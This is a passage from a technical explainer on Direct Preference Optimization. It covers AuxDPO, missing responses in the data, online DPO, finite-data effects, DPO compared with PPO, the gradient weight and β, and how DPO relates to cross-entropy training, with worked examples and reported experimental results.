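| AuxDPO | 5, 5, 50 | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.30 | 1.20 |

In the unbalanced dataset, most comparisons are between the first and third responses. Judges prefer the first 73% of the time, so θ rises and the best response becomes the least likely. The average reward falls below the reference model's, even though the labels are clean, the reference model covers every response and the optimisation is exact. RLHF with the correct reward can't lower the average reward below the reference model's, because θ = 0 gives the reference model with zero KL penalty, and any optimum elsewhere must have at least as much reward.

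AuxDPO, Gopalan and colleagues' proposed remedy, adds a trainable number δ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The δ values may account only for parts of the reward that don't affect RLHF. Near the reference model, the reward affects RLHF only through the sum Σ π_ref(y) r(y) ∇log π_ref(y). In the example this sum is (r_1 − r_2)/3, so adding the same amount to the first two rewards leaves it unchanged. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) can then be split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent with θ = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which δ can represent. The loss on a pair becomes −log σ(m + δ_w − δ_l), and a penalty keeps the average of δ∇log π_ref close to zero. The δ values are not used to generate text after training.

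The theory behind AuxDPO is accurate when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. At β = 1 in the example, the KL-penalised objective peaks near θ = −1, where the average reward is 1.42, so AuxDPO moves only about half as far as it should. With β around 0.01 to 0.1, which is common for language models, the policy can move much further from the reference model.

AuxDPO did better than DPO in experiments on three models of up to 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Training on correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro itself gave an accuracy on held-out questions of 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did clearly better when only a small part of the network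 was trainable, as one would expect if a limited policy class causes the problem. But the experiments don't measure how far the true reward lies from the surface, so the extra variables may help for some other reason. The extra variables also raised memory use on most of the graphics processors from about 29 to 82 GiB.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that DPO can do worse than RLHF when the policy class is too small, but that RLHF can do worse when the reward model's class is too small. Because the result also depends on comparison counts, it may help to choose deliberately which responses to compare. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the possible responses to a prompt as points in a graph and the comparisons between them as edges. It optimises how often to sample each edge before anyone labels the pairs and DPO begins.

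### Responses missing from the data

If the dataset omits some responses, the DPO loss leaves much of the policy undetermined, even when the policy is unrestricted and the labels are perfect. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have optimal probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 at β = 1. If the dataset compares only A and B, the loss is lowest whenever B is 1.63 times as likely as A. The probabilities (0.379, 0.619, 0.002) and (0.0038, 0.0062, 0.99) both satisfy this condition. RLHF doesn't leave C's probability undetermined, because the reward and the KL penalty apply to every response that the policy generates.

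*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If we take any minimiser of the DPO loss, multiply the probabilities of all the covered responses to a prompt by the same factor, and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way, we get another minimiser. The RLHF optimum is one of these many minimisers, but the loss does not favour it over the others.

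Kim and colleagues also prove that, for an idealised policy with separate parameters for each response, a gradient step leaves the probability of an uncovered response unchanged. In a real network, training on one response changes others through the shared weights. When they took a single step on one pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely, while unrelated responses barely changed. Generalisation can therefore fill gaps in coverage, but the responses it makes more likely are not guaranteed to be good.

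Which covered responses matter most? Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula for the case in which chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Independent draws of chosen and rejected responses already imply Bradley–Terry preferences with the reward log(π_w/π_l), although the formula is presented as free of that assumption. It therefore doesn't cover cyclic preferences. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the optimal policy is π_w itself, which is only as good as the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues suggest that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO more generally. At β = 0.1, however, the exponent 1/β is 10, so if a response is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, its reference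 probability is multiplied by 1,024 before normalisation. The optimal policy can then move well beyond the distribution of the chosen responses.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues support the importance of chosen responses. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and used a reward model to sort five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into tiers. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second-best lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. With the worst response always rejected, changing the chosen response from the second-worst to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

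A separate test kept the chosen responses identical and varied the quality gap between them and the rejected responses. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This seems to conflict with the delta learning hypothesis behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which emphasises the gap. The two findings are partly compatible, because pairing a mediocre chosen response with a worse one still doubled the SFT model's win rate, and a better chosen response then added more.

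### Online DPO

The obvious remedy for missing responses is to collect new ones as the policy changes. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round trains the policy with DPO, makes the result the new reference model and builds a new preference dataset. Replacing the reference model also changes the objective. If each round reached its exact optimum for the same reward, T rounds would give

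π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) exp(T · r(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with β/T. Two rounds at β = 1 would give A, B and C the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.5. So some of the gain from iteration may come from a weaker penalty rather than from fresh data. Online DPO with a fixed reference model doesn't weaken the penalty in this way.

A small share of on-policy data can help. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of a high-quality dataset on-policy, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. When the chosen responses were of lower quality, the same share raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

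If only the rejected responses are on-policy, online DPO turns out to be close to cross-entropy training. Pan and colleagues consider a fixed set of good chosen responses, with rejected ones freshly sampled from the policy. While the scaled margin is near zero, every pair's update has nearly the same weight, β/2. The push against the rejected responses then averages out, because

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

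The gradient then reduces to the cross-entropy gradient on the chosen responses, plus a small KL penalty. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, this kind of online DPO achieved a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for further SFT on the same chosen responses. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. Fresh rejected responses therefore add little if the chosen ones stay fixed.

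New data may not be the main reason iterative DPO does better than offline DPO. Iterative methods usually need a separate preference model to label the new responses. In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026), *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, identifies this model as a key factor. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, trains such a model and then distils its preferences into the policy. Some of the benefit of online training thus seems to be available without generating new responses.

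### Finite data and the condition on the reference model

The equivalence also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the population loss, which averages over unlimited judgements. For the earlier pair with an 80% preference, that minimum is at m = 1.39. A real dataset often contains only one judgement per pair. The loss on that judgement, −log σ(m), keeps falling as m grows, from 0.22 at m = 1.39 to 0.02 at m = 4. The same happens when the true preference is nearly certain, a case that motivated another loss, IPO.

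In practice, few passes over the data and low learning rates limit how far the margin grows. Shared weights also limit it, because conflicting labels on similar pairs act somewhat like repeated judgements of one pair. A reward model trained on single judgements also has no finite optimum for an isolated pair, but RLHF fixes the reward before it trains the policy and still penalises the policy's distance from the reference model. Wills and colleagues bound the error from finite data for an idealised network with bounded scores. One term halves when the number of comparisons quadruples, and another depends on the size of the network. The bound doesn't apply directly to a transformer trained by gradient descent.

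The difference between finite and unlimited data also matters for a recent challenge to the derivation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum makes each chosen response more likely than its rejected counterpart. By the formula for the optimal policy, this requires

log (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β

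For example, if the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and β = 0.1, the reward adds 10 nats to the log-probability ratio in favour of the chosen response. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 12 nats, the optimal policy still favours the rejected response by 2 nats.

The condition correctly describes when the optimal policy ranks a pair in the same order as the judges, but DPO and RLHF can have the same optimum without it. Kim and colleagues show that, under Bradley–Terry, the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss regardless of which response the reference model makes more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution in the derivation is valid either way. They argue that the two methods differ because DPO pushes the margin towards infinity while RLHF stops at a finite value. This is true when every label on a pair favours the same response,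 but then it is also true for good reference models. When the labels follow Bradley–Terry and some favour each response, DPO stops at the same margin as RLHF.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term averages only 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, judges would pick the better response only about 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably on the wrong scale for this test. The reference model's log-probability differences have a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, and differences in length alone can produce gaps of this size. The violations are therefore mostly pairs in which the reference model already gave the chosen response a lower probability than the rejected one.

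A poor reference model can still cause real trouble. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the result as the reference model for training on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), achieved 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. It subtracts a margin from m before applying the logistic function, so a pair needs a larger log-ratio margin to reach the same loss:

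margin = γ (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x))

The advantage was smaller with an ordinary reference model, 26.6% against 25.1%. The formula as written can't apply to whole-response probabilities. For a response with a probability of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ and the paper's γ of 0.25, the margin would exceed 10¹⁸, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities. The results suggest a larger margin helps when the reference model is bad, but they don't establish that the derivation of this margin is right.

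### DPO and PPO compared

The first comparisons favoured DPO. In the original 2023 paper's film-review test, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. The paper also tested both methods on summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's in 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. PPO's win rate fell much more at higher temperatures. When human judges compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. These models are now very old, and the outcome depended on how well the researchers had tuned PPO.

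A broader comparison a year later reversed the result. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained the same base models on the same preference data with both DPO and PPO, cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 examples. PPO did better on every dataset, and on one built from StackExchange, only PPO improved on the SFT model. On average, PPO was ahead by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding, 2.3 on safety and 3.4 on AlpacaEval 2, but behind by 2.5 on truthfulness.

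Even with the same preference data, PPO gets an additional training signal because it samples new responses and scores them with a reward model, which can help where the dataset has gaps. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of on-policy sampling, though Zhang's later result suggests that the explicit reward model accounts for a good part of the gain. The differences are also modest compared with the effect of data. On AlpacaEval 2, Pan and colleagues gained 10.7 points by improving the quality of the chosen responses without changing the algorithm. That is about three times PPO's average advantage, although the two studies used different models and versions of the score.

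## The DPO gradient and its weight

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF applies to the policy that minimises the loss. Training moves towards that policy in many small updates, each determined by the gradient of the loss. For a single pair, the update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response, scaling both changes by the same gradient weight. This weight depends on how far the policy has already separated the two responses, compared with the reference model.

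### The derivation

The loss on one pair is ℓ = −log σ(m), where m = βh and

h = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x) + log π_ref(y_l|x)

The chain rule gives the gradient in three steps. The derivative of the logistic function is σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), so

dℓ/dm = −σ′(m)/σ(m) = −(1 − σ(m)) = −σ(−m)

Since m = βh, the derivative with respect to h has an extra factor of β:

dℓ/dh = −β σ(−m)

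The last step differentiates h with respect to the policy's parameters. The reference model is frozen, so its two terms contribute nothing:

∇h = ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)

Multiplying these results gives

∇ℓ = −β σ(−m) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected one. The weight β σ(−m) is always positive, so it scales a pair's update but never reverses it. The reference model's probabilities appear only inside this weight.

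Rafailov and colleagues give the same formula in the main text of the DPO paper, but an appendix swaps the two responses inside the logistic function, which turns the weight into β σ(m). Implementing that version would give the most weight to pairs the policy already orders correctly.

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through these steps for a simplified policy, in which the log-ratio of a response is a linear function of fixed features minus a normalising constant. If v is the trainable parameters and d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, then m = β v·d and the gradient is −β σ(−m) d. Every update on this pair points along d, and only its size changes during training. In a transformer the direction changes too, because ∇log π depends on the current parameters.

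### What the weight measures

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the opposite of the recorded preference. It is close to 1 for a pair that the implicit reward orders badly wrong and close to 0 for a pair that it orders correctly by a wide margin:

| Scaled margin m | Margin h at β = 0.1 | Probability of the recorded preference, σ(m) | σ(−m) | Gradient weight at β = 0.1 |
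|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

A pair at m = −2 has about 49 times the weight of a pair at m = 4, whereas cross-entropy training weights every response in the data equally.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair has m = 0 and σ(−m) = 0.5. The first update therefore gives every pair the same weight, whether the preference is obvious or close and whether the pair is easy or hard for the model. The weights differ only after training has given the pairs different margins. Near m = 0, σ(−m) falls by about a quarter of any increase in m. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio margin must grow by 10 nats for σ(−m) to fall from 0.50 to 0.27.

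The DPO weight is high when the implicit reward ranks a pair wrongly. Descriptions of DPO often say only that the model ranks the pair wrongly, but the weight can be low even when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −60. After some training, the policy gives them −70 and −62. The log-ratio margin is 10 + 2 = 12, so at β = 0.1 the scaled margin m is 1.2 and the weight σ(−m) has fallen to 0.23. The policy still makes the rejected response about 3,000 times more likely than the chosen one.

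Conversely, the weight can be high even when the policy favours the chosen response. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −80, and the policy gives them −65 and −73, the margin is −12 and σ(−m) rises to 0.77. The policy still favours the chosen response by 8 nats, but the reference model favoured it by 20. The weight measures whether the policy has moved in the right direction from the reference model, and by how much. This is one reason implicit rewards and probabilities ranked so many validation pairs differently in the Mistral experiment on β.

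### The two roles of β

Written in terms of the log-ratio margin, the gradient weight is β σ(−βh). The β outside the logistic function scales the update for every pair. The β inside determines how quickly the weight falls as h grows. The following table shows both effects:

| β | h = −10 | h = 0 | h = 10 | h = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
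| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

At the start of training, β = 0.1 gives a weight ten times that of β = 0.01. By h = 50, the smaller β gives more than five times the weight of the larger one. Updates with a large β therefore start stronger but fade sooner than updates with a small β.

Kruzhilov checked the outer factor in training runs on HelpSteer3. When the policy equals the reference model, the gradient with respect to h is exactly −β/2, so the first gradient should be proportional to β. The average absolute gradient per parameter at the first logged step was 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0.002. The ratio of this gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β.

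The same coupling appears in many related losses. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives it for a loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the response and has no reference model. A larger β again strengthens the updates on pairs with a negative margin and makes the weight fall faster on pairs with a positive margin. A sweep over β at a fixed learning rate therefore changes the size of the updates, their distribution over the pairs, and the optimum.

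Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the outer factor from the gradient and leaves a weight of σ(−βh). Kruzhilov proposes a normalised loss of this kind to separate the size of the updates from the effect of β on their distribution. It has the same optimum as DPO for any β above zero. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 0.5 for every pair, whatever its margin, and the loss becomes linear in h.

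### Adam and the outer factor

In plain stochastic gradient descent, halving the outer factor β has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Most language-model training instead uses Adam or its variant AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, the numerator and the square root both shrink tenfold, so the step is almost unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, an older optimiser that rescales gradients in a similar way.

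Adam therefore cancels most of the outer β but not the inner one, so the relative weights of the pairs in a batch still depend on βh. The cancellation fails if the gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator. In Kruzhilov's runs the average gradient was about 0.008β, which would equal the usual ε of 10⁻⁸ only at a β of about 10⁻⁶. But many parameters have gradients far below the average, so ε can start to matter at a larger β. Kruzhilov observed weak training with AdamW at very small β, both on UltraFeedback and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. With plain gradient descent, training was already weak at larger values of β.

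The outer factor β also matters if the loss contains other terms. Adam rescales the sum of the gradients, so if a developer adds a cross-entropy term to the DPO loss, β still affects the balance between the two. β also matters with gradient clipping, which limits the length of the whole gradient before Adam uses it, because a large β can push the gradient over the limit when a small one doesn't.

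Adam can also weaken the effect of σ(−m) on step size. Suppose the weights of all pairs fall together from 0.5 to 0.05. With plain gradient descent, the steps become ten times smaller. Adam gradually compensates for this as the earlier, larger gradients fade from its running average of squared gradients. The gradient formula is therefore a better guide to each pair's relative influence within a batch than to how far the policy moves in each step.

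### Training without the weight

Without the weight, the loss would be

L = −log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)

which equals −h plus a constant. Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline of this kind under the name "unlikelihood", with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second term. They ran it in the film-review test but left it out of the comparisons on summarisation and dialogue, because it produced mostly meaningless text. In one sample, the summary of a Reddit post began with "girl" and then repeated "when" until almost the end. In another, a few words about an old woman led into the same repetition. The DPO paper presents this failure as a sign that the weight is important.

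The paper's appendix also gives a more specific explanation, which is that the baseline minimises the likelihood of the rejected response without any constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can decrease indefinitely as rejected responses become less likely. The name "unlikelihood" comes from a 2019 loss that avoids this problem. That loss is −log(1 − p) for an unwanted token with probability p, and its gradient with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which shrinks to zero as p approaches zero.

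The weight in DPO slows this process down. In the simplified policy with linear features, small gradient steps on a single pair change the scaled margin at a rate of c σ(−m), where c depends on the learning rate, β and the features. Starting from m = 0, the margin after time t satisfies

m + e^m = 1 + ct

At ct = 100 the margin is about 4.6, and at ct = 1,000 it is about 6.9. If the weight stayed at its initial value of one half, the margins would be 50 and 500. When every judgement of the pair agrees, the DPO margin grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

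When judges disagree, the weight also makes the margin settle at a finite value. In the earlier three-response example, judges prefer C to A 88% of the time. At m = 2, each judgement for C has a weight of 0.12 and each judgement for A has a weight of 0.88. The total pushes in the two directions are 0.88 × 0.12 and 0.12 × 0.88, so they cancel at the margin that corresponds to the true rewards. With constant weights, the majority would always push harder and the margin would never settle.

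The baseline's failure therefore doesn't establish that DPO works because it emphasises wrongly ordered pairs. Removing the weight changes both which pairs count most and whether the updates ever shrink. A loss that weighted all pairs equally but shrank its updates over time might also have avoided the collapse. The comparison can't separate these possibilities, since the samples were published without a coefficient or training length and the models are from 2023.

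Some evidence suggests that an unweighted loss can work for a limited time. Kruzhilov describes the straight-line limit of the normalised loss as useful but less regularised, and doesn't recommend it as the default. Ordinary DPO also comes close to this limit when β is small. At β = 0.01, which is near the best values in several of the experiments on β, the weight σ(−m) falls to 0.12 only when a pair's log-ratio margin reaches 200 nats. Pairs with margins between −20 and 20 all have weights between 0.45 and 0.55. The weight therefore probably differs little between pairs for much of such a run.

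### Changing which pairs count most

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner test because it keeps a fading weight and changes only which pairs the weight emphasises. It builds on a 2024 finding that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly before training, even though the weight appears to emphasise them. All implicit rewards are zero before training, so this finding must concern the ranking by probability, which the weight doesn't track.

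Their loss multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, where p = σ(m) and γ = 0.05. Differentiating −p^γ log p with respect to m gives a weight of

σ(−m) · p^γ (1 + γ log p)

in place of σ(−m). The extra factor is close to 1 when p is large and falls as p approaches zero, so it reduces the influence of badly misordered pairs. For comparison, the team also tried the opposite change, multiplying the loss by 1 − p. The three losses have the following weights, before the common factor of β:

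| Loss | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | Ratio of first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, −log p | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 7 |
| FocalPO, −p^0.05 log p | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Opposite change, −(1 − p) log p | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 36 |

Results were worse than DPO's with more emphasis on misordered pairs and better with less. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, FocalPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 33.1% to 34.6%. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gains were 1.9 and 0.7 points.

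The change in the weight is smaller than the paper's description suggests. The paper describes a bell-shaped curve that peaks near a margin of zero, but with γ = 0.05 the formula peaks between −2 and −2.5. FocalPO still gives a pair at m = −2 about six times the weight of a pair at m = 2. A gain of 6.5 points is surprising for so mild a change, and without length control the gain on the same model was only 2.3 points. The opposite change was also much stronger, so its poor result shows that extreme emphasis on misordered pairs is harmful, but doesn't show that DPO's own emphasis is harmful.

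Other experiments vary the weight on the rejected response alone. To test whether the choice of tokens mattered in their token-weighting method, Dutulescu and colleagues gave every rejected token the same weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. In another run, they drew each weight at random between 0 and 1. The uniform weight recovered much of the stability, so a smaller negative update helps even when it is not selective. The learned weights still scored 2.1 points higher on average than the uniform ones and 3.4 points higher than the random ones. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, these differences were 13 and 21 points. Both the size of the negative update and its distribution over tokens therefore mattered, at least for this model. The test doesn't isolate the effect of σ(−m), which multiplied the gradient in every version.

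*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on vision-language models, argues that DPO's weight fades too slowly, because even a small positive weight leaves a noisy update when the gradient of the rejected response is large and noisy. The variance of this part of the update is proportional to the square of the weight, so at m = 2 it is about 6% of its value at m = 0 if the underlying gradient is equally noisy at both points. The argument therefore depends on the gradient becoming much noisier during training. The paper adds a factor that approaches zero once the rejected response's average log-probability per token falls below a chosen floor. Unlike σ(−m), this factor depends on the response's absolute probability.

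### High weight and influence on the final model

A pair's weight differs from its influence on what the model finally learns. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how separate parts of the loss influence the final model. They took the fully trained model's responses as a target and looked back over training. Their main DPO tests used Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and Qwen3-1.7B.

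The method pairs held-out prompts with the final model's responses and defines the endpoint loss as their average negative log-probability. At an earlier checkpoint, the score of any part of the training loss is the inner product of two gradients:

score = ∇L_end · ∇L_part

A positive score means that a small gradient step on that part would make the final responses more likely. The scores closely matched the actual effect of single gradient steps. But they describe plain gradient steps, and the models were trained with AdamW, whose momentum and rescaling can change an update's direction.

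By the same formula, the score of a single pair is its weight multiplied by the inner product of −∇L_end with ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x). This inner product can be small or negative even when the pair's weight is high. During training, the pairs with the highest weights are those whose margins have grown least or have become negative, perhaps because they conflict with the rest of the data. The final responses reflect what the model learned, so these pairs may contribute less to them than their weights suggest.

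A part of the loss can also be useful despite a low score. Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into a positive part, which raises chosen responses, and a negative part, which lowers rejected ones. Early in training, the negative part pushed the model away from its final responses to prompts from a different dataset, yet removing it from this phase lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval. They take this as evidence that the negative part acts as a regulariser early on, restraining the positive part. Later in training the two parts exchanged roles, and removing the positive part from that phase lowered the win rate too. The same weight multiplies both parts of each pair's update throughout training.

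## How this training differs from cross-entropy

The positive part of a DPO update is the cross-entropy update on the chosen response, multiplied by a weight that changes during training. The negative part, which pushes down the probability of the rejected response, has no counterpart in cross-entropy training. As a result, the two methods stop changing the model at different points, and DPO can improve a model using responses that would make it worse under cross-entropy training.

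### One token in one context

Suppose that each response in a pair consists of a single token, w or l, in the same context. Cross-entropy training on w pushes the logits by e_w − p, the one-hot vector minus the policy's probabilities. DPO adds the opposite push for l and multiplies the sum by its gradient weight:

β σ(−m) [(e_w − p) − (e_l − p)] = β σ(−m) (e_w − e_l)

Cross-entropy training raises the target token's logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. When DPO compares a preferred token w with a rejected token l in the same context, these probability terms cancel in the gradient, so DPO raises the logit of w, lowers the logit of l by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged.

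The two pushes also fade for different reasons. The cross-entropy push on the logit of w is 1 − p_w, which shrinks as w becomes more probable. The DPO push shrinks as the log-ratio margin h grows. Suppose training raises the probability of w from 0.01 to 0.2 and lowers that of l from 0.5 to 0.1. The margin is then h = log 20 + log 5 = 4.6, and the pushes on the logit of w are:

| Loss | Before | After |
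|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.039 |

At β = 1, σ(−m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so training on this pair has almost stopped, although the policy produces w only 20% of the time. At β = 0.1, m is only 0.46 and σ(−m) is still 0.39, so the DPO push has shrunk by 23%, close to the 19% reduction in the cross-entropy push.

If the probability of w had stayed at 0.01 and that of l had fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, h would again be 4.6, so the DPO weight would be the same. The cross-entropy push would still be 0.99. If the reference model already gives w a probability of 0.95, cross-entropy training hardly changes it, but the first DPO update has its usual weight of β/2.

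Averaged over many examples, the two updates look more alike. If w is the target in a fraction q of the data for this context, the average cross-entropy push on its logit is q − p_w. If judges prefer w to l with probability q, the average DPO push is

β [q σ(−m) − (1 − q) σ(m)] = β [q − σ(m)]

In both cross-entropy training and DPO, the update depends on an observed frequency minus a predicted one. In cross-entropy training the model predicts how often a response w occurs, while in DPO it predicts how often w is preferred to another response l. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for responses that are each compared with several others, assuming the policy has separate parameters for each response. Under that assumption, one gradient step makes a response more likely if judges prefer it more often than the implicit reward predicts, and less likely if they prefer it less often than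 predicted.

The starting model therefore affects where DPO stops but not where cross-entropy training stops. In the example, the reference model makes l 50 times as likely as w. Suppose judges prefer w 80% of the time. Cross-entropy training on the tokens they pick ends with w four times as likely as l, whatever the starting model. DPO multiplies the reference model's odds of w over l by 4^(1/β). At β = 1 it stops with l 12.5 times as likely as w, and at β = 0.1 it stops with w about 21,000 times as likely as l.

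In longer responses, the probabilities no longer cancel everywhere. Tokens that the two responses share before they first differ cancel exactly, because their contexts are identical. After that point, each chosen token contributes β σ(−m)(e − p) in its own context, and each rejected token contributes the same expression with a minus sign. The push on a chosen token therefore shrinks as its probability or the margin of the whole pair grows. The push against a rejected token grows as that token becomes less likely, and only the factor σ(−m) counteracts this. Before multiplying by β σ(−m), the push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.9 at a probability of 0.1.

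All tokens in a pair share the weight σ(−m), so a change in one token's probability can shrink the gradient for the rest. If the policy learns to avoid a formatting mark in the rejected response and lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.0005, this alone adds 6.9 to h. At β = 1, σ(−m) then falls from 0.5 to 0.001 for every other token in both responses, whether or not the policy has learned anything from them. At β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.33. Cross-entropy training doesn't link tokens in this way, because the gradient on each token's logit depends on that token's own probability.

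### Cross-entropy as implicit reward learning

Despite these differences, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive cross-entropy training from the same KL-penalised problem as DPO. They start from imitation learning, in which a policy tries to match an expert:

min_π D_f(μ_π ‖ μ_E) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ_π and μ_E describe how often the policy and the expert reach each context and choose each token there. D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. Each f-divergence has a convex conjugate f*, and a standard identity turns the problem into a search for a reward r:

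−min_r { E_{μ_E} [f*(−r)] + max_π ( E_{μ_π} [r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) }

The inner maximum is the RLHF objective. For whole responses to one prompt, its value is β log Z(x). The team then chooses total variation as the divergence and takes its conjugate to be f*(t) = t, so the problem is to maximise E_{μ_E}[r] − β log Z(x). This is the expert's average reward minus the highest value that the objective allows. Replacing r with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x) cancels the partition function, as in DPO, and leaves

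β E_{μ_E} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The reference term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising this expression is ordinary cross-entropy training. If experts in the earlier three-response example produce A, B and C with the optimal probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, cross-entropy training reproduces those probabilities. At β = 1, the resulting implicit rewards are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, the same ones DPO learned from preferences.

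The demonstrations don't determine the scale of the reward. In the cross-entropy version, β only multiplies the loss, so doubling β would double the implicit rewards and leave the policy unchanged, whereas in DPO changing β changes the optimal policy.

The derivation also requires rewards for the same prompt to differ by at most 1, because the conjugate of total variation equals t only between −1/2 and 1/2 and is infinite elsewhere. Log-ratios can therefore differ by at most 1/β, a limit that cross-entropy training does not have. The limit is 100 nats at β = 0.01 but only 1 nat at β = 1, where the log-ratios in the example differ by 2.

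Wang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that SFT and DPO search the same set of policy-reward pairs. This is true but not very informative, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so any method that changes the policy moves within this set. The methods differ in the data they fit and the gradient they follow.

Cross-entropy training has no KL penalty because log π_ref is a constant in the objective and its gradient is zero, so nothing holds the policy near its starting point. The team therefore proposed a lower learning rate for SFT. They trained base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. They lowered the SFT learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama and 10⁻⁶ for Mistral, and kept the DPO settings the same.

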